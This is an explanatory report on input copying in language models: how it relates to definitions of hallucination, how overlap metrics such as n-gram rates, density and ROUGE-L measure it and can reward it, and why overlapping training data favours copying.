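# Input Copying in Generative Language Models and Its Origin in Training Data

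## What input copying is and when it counts as hallucination

Input copying is an error in which a generative language model repeats words or passages from its input when the task calls for something else. For example, a translation system may return a sentence in the original language, or a chatbot may answer a question by restating it. The input, also called the prompt or context (or, in translation, the source), is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions, worked examples and documents.

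One possible cause of the error is the training data. If the outputs in that data share many words with their inputs, a model can learn to repeat the input, even where it shouldn't. The most direct tests of this explanation come from machine translation. Fewer studies have tested it in question answering, and results for one task or kind of model may not hold for another.

### One question, three answers

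Suppose someone asks a model, "What causes the tides in the North Sea?" Here are three possible replies:

- Correct: "The tides in the North Sea are caused by the gravity of the moon."
- Copied: "The tides in the North Sea are caused by the tides."
- Fabricated: "The tides in the North Sea are caused by undersea volcanoes."

All three replies open with the same nine words, six of which come from the question, and that overlap is unobjectionable. The errors come after "caused by", where the sentence needs a cause. The copied answer repeats the thing to be explained, while the fabricated answer gives something false that the question did not supply. This report uses "fabrication" in that sense throughout.

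The two bad answers call for different checks. To catch the volcanoes, a reader has to know something about tides or look it up. To catch the copy, the reader needs only the question: strike out whatever it already contained and see whether a cause is left. Nothing is left but "are caused by". This check lets the volcano answer through, because volcanoes are at least a candidate cause. A fact-checker may in turn let the copied answer through, because it offers so little to look up. (Counting shared words is no substitute for either check, since the correct answer also shares many words with the question.)

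At least one benchmark, or standard test, applies both kinds of check. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) gives a model a long document and a request about it. Judge models then decide whether the prompt supports every claim in the response, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. That rule alone would reward a response that only repeats the prompt, so the benchmark also disqualifies responses that do not meaningfully address the request. In one example, a user asked for the "main causes" of an event. The document fully supported the response, but the response named no causes, although the document discussed stock market speculation, bank failures and trade policies. The copied tides answer would probably be disqualified too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a successor, keeps the same prompts and updates the judges.

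### How a model arrives at its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, write in its standard form:

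L = −Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the input, y_t is the output token at position t, and y_<t is the output tokens before it. In plain pre-training there is no separate input, so x is omitted. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, and it reaches zero only if every one of them is one. A model may therefore reach a low loss through a shortcut, a simple rule that scores well on the training data without doing the intended task.

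A model that has only been pre-trained is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls such models "completion machines" and describes two later training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and is usually called instruction tuning when the instructions cover many tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the model to produce responses that a second model, trained on human rankings, scores highly. Developers typically train a dedicated translation system directly on source sentences paired with their translations.

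Most current language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. An attention head weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the current position and carries information forward from those with the most weight. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If "Sea" followed "North" in the question, such a head raises the probability of "Sea" after "North" in the answer. A model without this ability would struggle to get names right.

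A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose the output. Suppose the model has written "The tides in the North Sea are caused by the" and gives "gravity" a probability of 0.5, "tides" 0.3 and "wind" 0.2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "gravity". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten continue with "tides" and end in the copied answer. The temperature setting, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, "gravity" rises to about 0.66 and "tides" falls to about 0.24. Beam search, common in translation, extends a fixed number of partial outputs by one token at a time, keeping those with the highest total probability.

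A copy can come from sampling an improbable token, but it can also be the model's most probable continuation. If the probabilities of "gravity" and "tides" were swapped, greedy decoding would copy every time. Huang and colleagues link higher temperatures to more hallucination, since sampling then picks improbable tokens more often. Lowering the temperature does not help when the copy is already the most probable continuation, because it makes that copy more likely.

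### The main definitions of hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered research on text generation through machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) similarly distinguishes hallucinations from other translation errors by their full or strong detachment from the source. By this test, an untranslated copy of the source is a bad translation but not a hallucination, because it is about as attached to the source as an output can be.

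*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and most later work starts from this definition. Faithfulness means agreement with the source, while factuality means agreement with the world. The survey distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts and which may be true. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic.

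The volcano answer is extrinsic if the question is the only source. It is intrinsic if the source is world knowledge, which Ji and colleagues report is the main practice in question answering. The copied answer fits neither type well, because it contradicts nothing in the question and adds no new material. It could count as hallucination only under the word "nonsensical", since a circular explanation is arguably a kind of nonsense. The underlying gap, which Brunello (2026) identifies in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, is that the intrinsic/extrinsic split leaves out instruction following, and that checking whether a model followed its instructions is a different task from checking its content.

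*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from what the user supplied. For example, a summary of a text about Hill calls him Lucas. Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict the model's own earlier output, as when a reply about the NBA commissioner starts with Silver and ends with Stern. Fact-conflicting hallucinations, such as the volcano answer, contradict world knowledge or cannot be checked against it. Liew and colleagues, among others, still use this scheme.

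The copied answer is harder to classify, because the survey supports two readings. Zhang and colleagues count the task instruction as part of the user's input and write that a response that conflicts with the instruction typically reflects a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. On that reading, the copied answer would be input-conflicting. But they also list problems that are *not* hallucination, and one of these closely resembles the tides example. Asked for the capital of France, a model replies, "The capital of a European country." Zhang and colleagues classify this as ambiguity, because the reply is not incorrect but does not give the user what they needed.

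Huang and colleagues give a more definite classification, which separates factuality hallucination, a conflict with verifiable facts, from faithfulness hallucination, a conflict with the user's input or within the output itself. The three subtypes of faithfulness hallucination are context inconsistency, logical inconsistency and instruction inconsistency. In their example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it counts as a hallucination because the model did not do what the user asked. Returning the English question unchanged, the kind of copying that matters most in translation, would qualify at least as clearly. The copied tides answer is also an instruction inconsistency if a question counts as an instruction to answer it.

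Even a more detailed taxonomy has no category for copying. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines eleven types of hallucination and divides instruction inconsistency into doing the wrong type of task and missing a requirement such as format, length or subject. The untranslated sentence plausibly counts as doing the wrong type of task. The tides answer doesn't fit neatly as either a missed requirement or structural incoherence, a type that covers redundant or repetitive statements that add no value.

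### Is a copied answer a hallucination?

Definitions that require unsupported content most naturally exclude input copying, because every content word of the copied answer comes from the question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) belongs in this group. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and criticises both the Zhang and the Huang taxonomies for confusing hallucination with factual error. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar definition from Augenstein and colleagues, based on whether a response matches the evidence the model was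 supposed to use. This definition is hard to apply to the copied answer. No document accompanies the tides question, so the relevant evidence is whatever the model learned in training, and the copied answer neither conflicts with that evidence nor uses it.

Liu and colleagues give the most exact version of the content view. An evaluator first fixes a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), which parts of it the model has access to, and a policy for conflicts between sources, then breaks the output into claims. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false in the reference world. Other errors don't count as hallucinations. For models that act in an environment, they list instruction-following failures separately, described as "Correct beliefs, goal ignored."

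The copied answer about the tides is harder to classify than it looks. Read literally, it claims that the tides cause the tides, which is false, so a strict evaluator would have to mark it as a hallucination. A lenient evaluator would treat the sentence as an empty formula and find no false claim in it. The verdict therefore depends on whether the evaluator checks words or claims, and on how charitably they read. This difficulty disappears when the model only repeats the question. The reply "What causes the tides in the North Sea?" asserts nothing, so no definition based on false claims can apply to it.

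On definitions that include failing to follow the instruction, both the circular answer and the bare echo are hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also counts them as hallucinations, which it defines as confident incorrectness. It classifies every response as correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed error, and a copied answer is a committed error because it is neither correct nor hedged. The paper then sorts errors by testing about ten paraphrases of the question that add no hints. If any paraphrase produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", because the model could access the knowledge all along. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". Copying the tides question would be a semantic illusion if the model mentions the moon when the question is rephrased. This distinction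 seems useful whether or not copying is called hallucination.

Their reason for singling out confident errors applies less well to input copying. They argue that a confidently wrong statement is dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check it. The volcano answer fits that description. Anyone who reads the copied answer with the question in mind will see that it is a copy, although a reader might miss one that is buried in a long document or left untranslated in a language they do not know.

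Researchers are far from agreeing on what counts as hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Brunello adds that the field has no measurable definition. For tracing an error to its cause, counting copies and fabrications separately matters more than whether both are called hallucinations. A single rate that combines them cannot show which one a change in training data affected, and whether the two rise and fall together has to be measured.

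### Recitation, loops and quotation

Models also recite text they memorised in training, whereas in input copying the words come from the prompt. Ji and colleagues count recitation as a form of hallucination because a recovered email address or phone number appears nowhere in the input and so is not faithful to it. By the same reasoning, input copying is not hallucination. Changing the prompt usually distinguishes the two. If "the North Sea" becomes "the Bay of Fundy" in the question, a copied answer changes with it, while a recited passage tends to stay the same. Some cases are mixed, because a prompt may itself resemble text from the training data.

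In a loop, a model repeats its own output: "The tides are caused by the currents, which are caused by the currents, which are caused by the currents." Ji and colleagues mention such loops under degeneration, a term for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetition. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) has a broader category, response repetition, for answers that restate the same sentence, meaning or conclusion enough to harm quality. One of its examples is a response that gives a painting's title and artist in a heading and again in a list of basic information. Unlike in input copying, the repeated words need not come from the prompt. However, a reply that starts by copying the question can turn into a loop, because each token a model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

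Legitimate quotation is the hardest of these to separate from input copying, because its words also come from the prompt. Copying is an error when the copied words appear where the answer should be. A summary has to keep the names in the article, and a user may ask for an exact passage. Even repetition that nobody requested can help. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, three such models began by restating the problem in 71% to 86% of cases. For one of the models, solutions with a restatement were right 63.8% of the time and those without it 57.2%, though the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A second test gave stronger evidence. When a restatement was inserted into failed solutions, accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points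 for two reasoning models, but a base model without reasoning training did not improve.

### Names for the phenomenon

Input copying has no standard name. Papers also call it source copying, context copying, copy bias or prompt echoing. Hao and colleagues call the helpful kind "Echo of Prompt", and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses "instruction echoing" for responses that reproduce all or part of the prompt, or paraphrase it.

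These terms refer to different things. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, count a reply as a prompt echo only if it begins with the full prompt or with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. Their criterion deliberately excludes answers that quote the prompt later on. It also excludes the copied tides answer, which begins with "The", while the question begins with "What". *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* uses a much broader criterion and finds part of the prompt, word for word, in 29.3% of one model's responses before the training it studies. Many of those responses may have been good answers. Rates of "echoing" from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing what each paper counted.

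## How copying is measured

Most measures of copying count the words, or runs of words, that an output shares with its input. Researchers can apply the same formulas to a model's answers and to the target outputs in its training data, then compare how much each copies. Measuring input copying is difficult mostly because these formulas cannot distinguish shared words that belong in the output from those that don't.

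### Shared words and word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the North Sea" is a 3-gram, or trigram. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, define an n-gram overlap rate for an input x and an output y of m tokens. They list every n-gram in the input, slide a window of n tokens along the output, and count how often the window's contents are on the list:

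Overlap_n(y‖x) = (n-token windows of y that also occur in x) / (m − n + 1)

The score's denominator is the number of windows in the output. An exact copy of the prompt scores 1. An output that repeats one long phrase from the prompt over and over scores nearly as high, because the same phrase can match any number of times.

Fang and colleagues compute the rate for both n = 3 and n = 10 because the two rates measure different things. The trigram rate measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in the prompt. Some of these matches are accidental, because phrases like "in the north" appear in any text on the subject, and a longer prompt contains more of them. Ten identical tokens in a row rarely occur by accident, so the 10-gram rate measures how much the model copied word for word.

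Small edits lower the 10-gram rate much more than the trigram rate. Suppose a model copies a 30-word passage but changes one word in the middle. Then 89% of the trigrams still match (25 of 28), but only 52% of the 10-grams do (11 of 21). If the model changes every tenth word, 75% of the trigrams still match and none of the 10-grams do. A high 10-gram rate is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a model that copies with light edits can still have a low one.

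With n = 1, the rate is simply the share of output words that occur in the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, call this the copying ratio and compute it over a whole test set:

copying ratio = (copied words in all outputs) / (words in all outputs)

The copying ratio counts whole words and excludes punctuation, which is similar across languages. It is useful in translation, where few words apart from names and numbers should stay the same. It is much less useful when the input and output share a language, because a long English prompt contains most of the common words that any English answer would use.

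The way a researcher prepares the text also changes the result. The copied answer in the previous section was "The tides in the North Sea are caused by the tides." If the researcher splits the text at spaces and keeps capitals and punctuation, 5 of the answer's 11 words match the question, because "The" differs from "the" and "Sea" from "Sea?". Lower-casing the text and removing punctuation raises the count to 8. Reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "caused" matches "causes", raises it to 9.

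Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to find training pairs whose target was wrongly a copy of the source. They compare the words in the two sentences, excluding punctuation and numbers, by intersection over union:

IoU(x, y) = (distinct words in both x and y) / (distinct words in x or y)

They label the target a copy if the result is at least 50%. If both sentences have k distinct words and share c of them, the score is c / (2k − c), so they must share at least two thirds of their distinct words to reach 50%. The rule finds near-complete copies, including reordered ones. It misses a target that copies the first half of a sentence and translates the second, which scores about 33%. It would also miss a chatbot reply that repeats the question and then continues at length, because every new word enlarges the union.

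### Measures of longer passages

A longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of words that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman", it is "police the gunman", three words long. *Simplifying Paragraph-level Question Generation via Transformer Language Models* (Lopez, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) used the LCS to measure how much a small model copied from a paragraph when writing questions about it, and found an average of 6.25 tokens. Because gaps are allowed, a long paragraph will contain many of a question's common words in the right order by chance. The measure also undercounts copied phrases that have changed places, and Lopez and colleagues had noticed questions that seemed to reverse the order of phrases from the paragraph.

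Research on summarisation supplies two measures that treat copied passages as units. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, start at the first word of a summary and look for the longest run from there that also occurs in the article. They mark that run as a fragment and continue after it, skipping any word that the article does not contain. For a summary of |S| words with fragments f of length |f|:

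Coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

Density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

If a 10-word summary contains copied fragments of three and four words, its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. A single seven-word fragment would leave coverage at 0.7 but raise density to 4.9, because density squares the length of each fragment. Since one word counts as a fragment, coverage equals the n-gram overlap rate for n = 1.

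Density has no fixed maximum. An exact copy of 20 words scores 20, and one of 200 words scores 200. Summaries in *PeerSum* (2022), a dataset of peer-review summaries, had lower coverage than those in three comparison datasets but higher density. According to the paper, this density reflects only the raw length of the copied fragments, which might be long technical terms, and not their share of the summary.

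Whether a high score is good depends on the task. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute coverage and density for answers based on a supplied document. They train models to score higher because these answers are supposed to stick to the document.

Okulska and colleagues apply their 40% threshold for prompt echo only to the beginning of a reply. They label a reply a full echo if it reproduces the whole prompt, and a partial echo if it passes the threshold but departs from the prompt before the end. They chose some of their test prompts with a looser rule, accepting a prompt if any of ten replies contained a run of at least 40% of it anywhere in the reply.

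An accidental match is unlikely on those prompts, which had between 24 and 192 tokens. On a short question, the labels can be wrong. If the prompt is "What causes the tides in the North Sea?", then "What causes the tides in the North Sea is the gravity of the moon" is a clumsy but correct answer, yet it is labelled a partial echo because it repeats every word of the question before continuing.

### The tides answers compared

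The table below shows the main measures for the three answers from the previous section, lower-cased and without punctuation. It also includes a shorter correct answer: "The moon causes the tides in the North Sea."

| Answer | Words found in question | Trigrams found in question | Intersection over union | LCS with question | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ("the tides") | 8 of 11 (73%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 50% | 6 | 3.6 |
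| Fabricated ("undersea volcanoes") | 6 of 11 (55%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 42% | 6 | 3.3 |
| Correct ("the gravity of the moon") | 8 of 14 (57%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 38% | 6 | 2.7 |
| Correct, shorter | 8 of 9 (89%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 75% | 7 | 5.6 |

The copied and fabricated answers have the same trigram overlap. All four matching trigrams come from the opening phrase, "the tides in the North Sea". The faulty ending of the copied answer adds none, because "by the tides" does not occur in the question. Single-word overlap separates the two answers better, but by only two words.

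The shorter correct answer has the highest score in every column, so any threshold low enough to flag the copied answer would flag this one too. Overlap alone therefore cannot distinguish copying, fabrication, and a good full-sentence answer from one another.

Counting only nouns helps a little. All four nouns in the copied answer come from the question, compared with three of four in both the volcano answer and the shorter correct one. But this method fails when the question contains the answer. If a model is asked "Does the moon or the wind cause the tides?" and correctly replies "The moon", its answer is counted as entirely copied.

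### Separating mistakes from useful copying

One remedy is to check the copied words against a reference, meaning an output that a person wrote for the same input. Liu, Wang and colleagues define the copying error rate this way:

copying error rate = (copied words that do not occur in the reference) / (copied words)

In one of their examples, the English source contains "Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi". A system's seven-word German translation keeps "Marshal", "Hussein" and "Tantawi", so the copying ratio is 3/7, or 43%. The reference translation also has "Hussein" and "Tantawi", but it has "Feldmarschall" for the title, so one of the three copied words is an error and the copying error rate is 33%.

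The copying error rate works less well when the question and answer are in the same language. If the longer correct tides answer is the reference, the circular answer has a rate of zero even though it is wrong, because all eight of its copied words occur somewhere in the reference. If the reference is the shorter "the gravity of the moon", five of the circular answer's eight copied words count as errors, but so do four of the longer correct answer's eight, because it restates the question.

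Human outputs can also serve as a baseline for the total amount of copying. *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* (2020) measures the share of n-grams in machine-written questions about an article that also occur in the article, and finds it much higher than for questions written by people. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, restrict the comparison to nouns, names and numbers. About 13% of those in their system's answers also occurred in the question, against 8% in human answers. Such an excess suggests that a system copies too much overall, but does not show which outputs contain mistaken copying.

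With a long input, researchers can separate the parts that matter from the rest. Fang and colleagues use arithmetic problems buried in irrelevant text. A program generates both, so the researchers know exactly which passages the model needs. They call these the key evidence and compute a grounding ratio:

r = Overlap_10(y‖x_key) / Overlap_10(y‖x_distractor)

A higher ratio means that a larger share of the copying comes from the key part of the prompt. A model that copied the whole prompt would have a ratio of roughly the length of the key part divided by the length of the rest, so ratios from prompts with different amounts of irrelevant text are not directly comparable. The method also works only on prompts that contain irrelevant text, so it cannot be used on the tides question, which has none.

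The cleanest approach is to choose inputs for which copying and understanding lead to different answers. For example, if the question is "What, if not the wind, causes the tides in the North Sea?", the reply "the wind" can only be a mistake. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does something similar with invented words. A rule in the prompt calls for one ending, while the most similar worked example has another. If the model gives the copied form a probability of p_c and the form that follows the rule p_r, the score is:

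P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

A score above 0.5 means the model favours the copy. This kind of test gives much clearer evidence than an overlap count, but only about the prompts the researchers built, so it can't show how often models copy in ordinary use.

### How a quality score can reward copying

Comparing an output with a reference can also hide copying, if the score rewards every word the two have in common. ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for judging summaries, is a well-known case. It uses the longest common subsequence of the output and the reference. If the reference has m words and the output n words, then:

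R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n, F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

R is recall, the share of the reference that the output matches, and P is precision, the share of the output that matches the reference. β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to F = 2·LCS/(m + n). In the summarisation evaluations that Lin describes, β was so large that only recall counted, so padding an output did not lower its score.

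The next table scores five replies to the tides question with β = 1, using the longer correct answer as the reference.

| Reply | LCS with reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The tides in the North Sea are caused by the tides. | 10 | 0.80 |
| The tides in the North Sea are caused by undersea volcanoes. | 9 | 0.72 |
| What causes the tides in the North Sea? | 6 | 0.55 |
| The gravity of the moon. | 5 | 0.53 |
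| The moon causes the tides in the North Sea. | 6 | 0.52 |

The two wrong answers score highest. Even the question alone scores higher than either correct answer, because the reference restates most of the question and ROUGE-L counts this overlap toward the score.

Krishna and colleagues showed that this happens on a real benchmark, ELI5, which contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and paragraph-length reference answers written by people. Since longer outputs tend to score higher on this benchmark, they repeated each question five times and submitted the result as the answer. They compared these answers with those of two earlier systems, RAG and BART + DPR, which retrieve documents and use them to write an answer. The table gives ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

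| Output | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| System built by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

Although it answers nothing, the repeated question beat both earlier systems on the validation set and RAG on the test set. It did not beat BART without retrieval, which scored 20.6 on the test set. On a different score, based on single words regardless of their order, the repeated question fell below both retrieval systems on the validation set.

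The researchers' own system scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answer, yet people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. ROUGE-L was therefore a poor guide to quality on this task, even for systems not designed to exploit it.

### Current evaluation methods

The systems in that comparison are long out of date, and evaluators of long answers now rely much less on shared words. Many use a language model as a judge to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human choices between two long answers. They also scored a sample of the answers on nine qualities, including completeness, relevance and factuality, using a tool that checks individual claims to score factuality. A simple statistical model using those nine scores predicted the human choice 68% of the time. GPT-4o,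 an older model, made the same choice as people 69% of the time when used as a judge. It chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. This bias could favour an answer padded with text from the prompt.

Newer judges have problems with long texts too. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared them with experts on outputs that averaged more than 9,000 tokens. On outputs other than creative writing, Qwen3-Max agreed with the experts 58% of the time on its own and 67% with reference material. GPT-5.2's agreement rose from 45% to 53% with a list of criteria, but fell back to 45% with both criteria and references.

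For short answers, matching words is still a reasonable method. In *ListQA* (2026), people graded 3,313 items from model-written lists. A language-model judge matched their grades on 92.8% of the items, and a simple threshold on shared words matched them on 89.3%.

A language-model judge can also mistake the words of a question for an answer to it. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) inserted search queries, or single words from them, into passages of random words. The models tended to label these passages as relevant more often than random passages without the insertion. They were judging search results, so the size of the effect may differ for grading answers. An evaluator can check a judge for this weakness by submitting the repeated question as an answer, as Krishna and colleagues did with ROUGE-L.

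## Why training on overlapping text makes copying pay, in theory

A correct guess lowers the training loss, however the model arrived at it. If the correct tokens often occur in the input, a model can therefore lower its loss by favouring input words in general, before it has learned what any of them mean.

### The loss argument

A model with a single adjustable number shows how this works. A language model computes a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Now add a number b to the score of every token that occurs in the input. A higher b makes all input words more probable and all other words less so. At one position in the training text, the slope of the loss with respect to b is:

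dL/db = P(input words) − c

P(input words) is the total probability the model gives to words from the input, and c is 1 if the correct token is one of them and 0 if not. The average of c over the training data is the overlap rate, the share of correct tokens that occur in the input. Training moves b against the slope, so b rises while the average probability of input words is below the overlap rate and settles when the two are equal. This process doesn't depend on what the words mean. A real model has billions of parameters and can learn when to copy, but training first pushes it in the same direction.

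Favoring the input's tokens can lower the loss a lot. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the input has 1,000 distinct tokens, and the overlap rate is 60%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has an average loss of 10.8 nats per token. If it instead splits 60% of the probability evenly among the input's tokens and 40% evenly among the rest, the average loss falls to 9.1.

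An overlap rate of 60% is realistic. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pre-training corpus, appear earlier in their 4,000-token context. This overstates how much copying alone can improve prediction, because many repeats are words like "the", which a model could predict from their frequency. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives better evidence. It examines tokens that models predict well even though similar contexts were rare in training. For 61% of these tokens, the preceding token had already occurred in the same text, followed by the same continuation, compared with 11.2% for other tokens.

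Most of this copying is correct, since an article about tides keeps using the word "tides". But a falling loss does not show whether a model also copies where it shouldn't. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested models at many points in their training on unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but "John" has appeared twice. Early in training, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Over the surrounding period, its loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. Accuracy dipped in the same way in nine other training runs. The models later recovered to near-perfect accuracy, so further training can correct a copying habit if the data include cases where copying gives the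 wrong word. The experiments do not establish why copying comes first.

Copying is also not always easy to learn. Godey and Artzi found that standard transformers fail a trivial copying task when the vocabulary is large, and they trace this to the narrow final layer through which every prediction passes. When they added a component that can point directly at earlier tokens, models with full attention reached the same loss 1.25 times faster. In theory, copying lowers the loss on overlapping text, but how quickly a model learns to copy also depends on its architecture.

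### Spurious overlap and shortcuts

Overlap in training data is spurious when it predicts the right output in that data but not when people use the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that each come with a passage, and every answer is a phrase from the passage, so the overlap rate is 100%. A user then asks what causes the tides in the North Sea, without providing a passage. A model that has learned to answer with words from the input can copy only from the question, so it may give an answer such as "the tides".

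A rule like "use words from the input" is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut works on the training data and on held-out examples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from both, while the intended solution works on all three. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, and does no better than chance once the shapes move.

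A held-out test from the same dataset cannot expose a copying shortcut, because it contains the same overlap. Translation researchers had an advantage because, as Ott and colleagues note, people curate the standard translation test sets by hand, and those sets never contain copies, although the training data do. More data of the same kind would not help either, since systematic biases persist in very large datasets, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes one hypothesis that models rely on spurious features because using a feature present in most training examples lowers the training error. Remedies based on this idea ensure that the model also sees enough examples without the feature.

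Researchers do not agree on a formal definition of "spurious", and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares several. One definition treats any single feature as spurious if it carries information about the correct output. Nearly all useful overlap would then be spurious, including the names that a summary has to keep. A causal definition fits overlap better. If "the North Sea" becomes "the Bay of Fundy" in an article, the name in a correct summary has to change too, which means this overlap reflects a real dependence.

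### One copy against many translations

The loss argument concerns single words. A separate argument explains why a few whole copies in the training data can have a large effect, even on a model that fits its data perfectly.

Suppose that a share ε of the training pairs are copies, meaning that the target repeats the source. Each source also has N valid translations, all equally likely. A model cannot reach the lowest loss by ignoring the copies, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a target that does occur approaches zero. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) makes this point about invalid targets in general. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so the copy gets probability ε and each translation gets (1 − ε)/N. The copy is the most probable single output if:

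ε > (1 − ε)/N, or equivalently N > (1 − ε)/ε

At ε = 1%, this happens once N passes 99. That is not many translations, because the number doubles with every independent choice between two wordings.

| Share of copies in training data | Copy is most probable when N exceeds | Two-way wording choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 2% | 49 | 6 |
| 1% | 99 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 |

*Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) works out the 1% case. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a general formula for M equally likely bad outputs and N good ones, in which a bad output becomes the most probable when the bad share of the data, ε, exceeds 1/(1 + N/M). With ten bad outputs and 20 good ones, that threshold is a third. With ten bad outputs and 2^100 good ones, it is about 8 in 10^30. The threshold is especially low for copying because each input has many translations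 but only one exact copy, so M = 1.

The argument is weaker for real translations because they are not equally likely, and the copy must be more likely than the most common one. At ε = 1%, the copy is less likely than any translation that makes up more than about 1% of the genuine ones. Ott and colleagues found a stock sentence from the European Parliament, "(The President cut off the speaker)", nearly 800 times in their training data, with 36 different translations. The most common of these must account for at least 1 in 36, or 2.8%, so a 1% share of copies would not make the copy the most likely output. The argument is strongest for long or open-ended outputs, where no single wording is common.

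### Why search suffers more than sampling

Suppose 1% of a perfectly trained translation model's training pairs were copies, and the model translates 1,000 sentences that each have 200 equally likely translations. Sampling returns about ten copies, because it reproduces the proportions in the data. Searching for the most probable output returns 1,000 copies, because for every sentence the copy has a probability of 1% and each translation has just under 0.5%.

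Yoshida compares this to predicting the next frame of a television picture when one frame in a thousand is black. If there are more than about a thousand equally likely real frames, the best single guess is a black screen, however well the predictor models the programme. Search helps with other kinds of noise. In a set of stories where one word in ten is misspelled at random, a typical 100-word sample has about ten errors, while the most probable story has none.

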